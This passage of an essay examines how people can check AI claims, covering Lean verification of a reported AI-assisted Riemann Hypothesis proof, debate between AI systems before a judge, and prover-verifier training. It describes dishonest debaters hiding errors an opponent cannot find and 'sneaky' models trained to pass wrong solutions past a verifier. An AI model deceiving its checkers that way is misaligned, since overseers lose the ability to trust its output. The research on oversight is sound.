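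The checkers also don't have to trust the code they examine. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they worked on an inert copy of the proof, so that nothing malicious in the original files could interfere. Andrew Sutherland of MIT separately confirmed that the main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

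Durán and Jongsma's regress, in which a second opaque program is used to justify trusting the first, is a weaker objection to proof checkers than to heat maps, because programmers can read a proof checker and test it on false proofs. Two of the checkers also come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. Somebody still has to trust a computer, as Tymoczko said, but the kind of trust is the same for every theorem and doesn't depend on who found the proof.

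Hardwig thought that a chain of trust must end with somebody who has the evidence. Anyone with enough disk space can now have all the evidence for the Riemann Hypothesis, though perhaps nobody understands it. Alpöge wrote that he was presenting the argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics".

The Clay Mathematics Institute has not yet awarded the prize for the Navier–Stokes problem. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. The institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026) calls the announcement a moment of enormous historic significance, but says that reaching "the required state of rigorous human understanding" will be arduous. The institute still refers to "claims" that somebody has settled the problem.

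This caution is reasonable for a prize that is partly meant to reward understanding, but it would be unreasonable as a general rule for belief. Mathematicians have published many results that assume the Riemann Hypothesis, and anyone who needs one of them can now drop the assumption without waiting two years. Adapting the proof to a related problem will have to wait until people have worked out how the proof works. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has already circulated a draft that explains the proof's methods.

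### Settling an argument by checking one step

Most claims have no formal statement for a computer to check. *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, another post by the Yang–Mills critic, contrasts claims in OpenAI's announcement that can be formally checked with claims that can't. A long and badly written paper may be worth reading if Lean has verified an important new theorem in it. But OpenAI also claimed to have completed the Standard Model of particle physics, and no formal check could show that a mathematical construction describes the real world.

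In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed checking such claims by having AI systems argue with each other in front of a human judge. They hoped that lying would be harder than exposing a lie, so that an honest system would usually win.

An invented dispute over the total of 1,024 receipts shows how a debate can work. One system gives £51,200 and the other £51,300, and the judge doesn't have time to add up the receipts herself. She asks each system to split them into the same two halves and give a total for each. Because the overall totals differ, the totals for at least one half must differ too. She picks a half where they differ and has the systems split it again. After ten splits, they differ on a single receipt. She checks that one receipt out of 1,024 and learns which system was wrong about it.

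Irving and colleagues showed that debates of this kind could, in theory, let a judge with limited time settle the same very large class of problems as Shamir's interactive proofs. They also ran a small experiment in which the judge, a simple program, saw only six pixels of each picture of a handwritten digit. It identified 59.4 per cent of digits correctly when the pixels were random, and 88.9 per cent when two opposing systems took turns choosing them.

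Debate between two systems works only if the judge can settle the last step herself and the honest system can find the step that is wrong. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described debates between people in which the second condition failed. A dishonest debater could build a long argument containing an error that an honest opponent could not locate, even knowing that the conclusion was false. In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a form of debate that avoids this problem in theory by making one system estimate how likely each step is to be true. Their proof assumes that the conclusion does not depend on very small changes in those estimates, an assumption that may not hold for many real arguments.

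Experiments with language models have had mixed results. In a 2024 study by Akbir Khan and colleagues, two models that had read a story argued for opposite answers to questions about it, and judges who had not read the story then answered the questions. Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without help. But the models could quote the story, and software marked the real quotations, so the judges had some facts they could rely on. In the same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that debate helped AI judges most when the debaters had information the judge lacked. When the judge lacked ability instead, as in mathematics problems, debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer alone.

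The later evidence is no more decisive. Salman Rahman and colleagues reported in 2025 that people judged disputed claims about COVID-19 about 10 per cent more accurately after hearing two AI systems debate them than after hearing one adviser. But in Palod and colleagues' 2026 study, participants who saw arguments for and against each exam answer did no better than those who read the model's reasoning. These participants could not check any step of the physics, as the judge can check the receipt. Without a step the audience can check, a debate tests only which side is more persuasive, and Hackenburg and colleagues' results with listeners showed that this is weak evidence of which side is right.

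### Training models to write solutions that others can check

Developers can also train a model to write answers that a weaker reader can check. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in 2024 with school mathematics problems. They trained a small model, the verifier, to tell right solutions from wrong ones. They also trained a larger model to write solutions that the verifier would accept, which had to be right when the model played a "helpful" role and wrong when it played a "sneaky" one. They then trained the verifier on the sneaky solutions, and it became harder to fool.

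When the researchers rewarded the larger model only for right answers, its solutions became harder for people to follow, and people judging them under time pressure made more mistakes. Training against the verifier made the solutions easier for people to judge, even though no person took part in that training. However, the model's accuracy improved less. The problems were meant for children, so the study doesn't show that the method works on problems the reader couldn't solve.

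DeepSeek, a Chinese company, applied a similar idea to much harder mathematics in November 2025. It trained one model to grade written proofs and another to write proofs that would get good grades, and used a further check to penalise the grader for reporting faults that did not exist. It reported that the system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, on which most entrants score in single figures. The grader cannot guarantee that a proof is sound, because it learned from human marks and will pass a flawed proof if it fails to detect the errors. Lean does not have this weakness when checking validity, which may be why companies now use it for their largest claims. Unlike Lean, though, a grader can assess proofs as people write them, including the parts that are meant to explain.

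### Forecasts, strategy and values

All these methods require that the checker can find out some answer for herself, such as how she swapped the balls, what a receipt says, or whether a line follows from the one before. She can't check a forecast of who will govern a country in 30 years this way until the 30 years are up.

People can still catch some bad forecasts before the outcome is known. In 2023, Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr suggested checking whether an AI system's answers are consistent with each other when nobody yet knows the right answers. If a system gives a 35 per cent chance that something will happen by 2035 and a 30 per cent chance that it will happen by 2040, at least one figure is wrong. A perfect forecaster would pass this test, but passing it does not show that a forecaster is accurate. A system that gave every event a 50 per cent chance of happening by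 any date would also pass.

Advice about strategy can be partly checked. In Hex, the rules determine who can force a win, so a prover could in principle convince a verifier who plays badly. But a company deciding whether to buy a rival has no list of permitted moves, and its competitors may do something nobody thought of. Its directors can check the adviser's arithmetic and the facts he cites, and can have a second adviser look for what he left out. If they buy the rival, they will see how the purchase turned out, but not what would have happened without it. One result is also weak evidence about the quality of the advice, just as one patient's death is weak evidence about a doctor's skill.

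Advice about values is harder to check. Suppose a man asks an AI system whether he should give up his job to look after his mother. He can check what a nursing home costs and what her doctors expect. Two systems arguing opposite sides might remind him of something he had forgotten, such as what she said she wanted. But if they agree on all the facts and still disagree about how much of his own life he owes her, he has nothing to check their answers against. He can decide which side he finds more convincing, but he would be making his own judgement rather than checking theirs.
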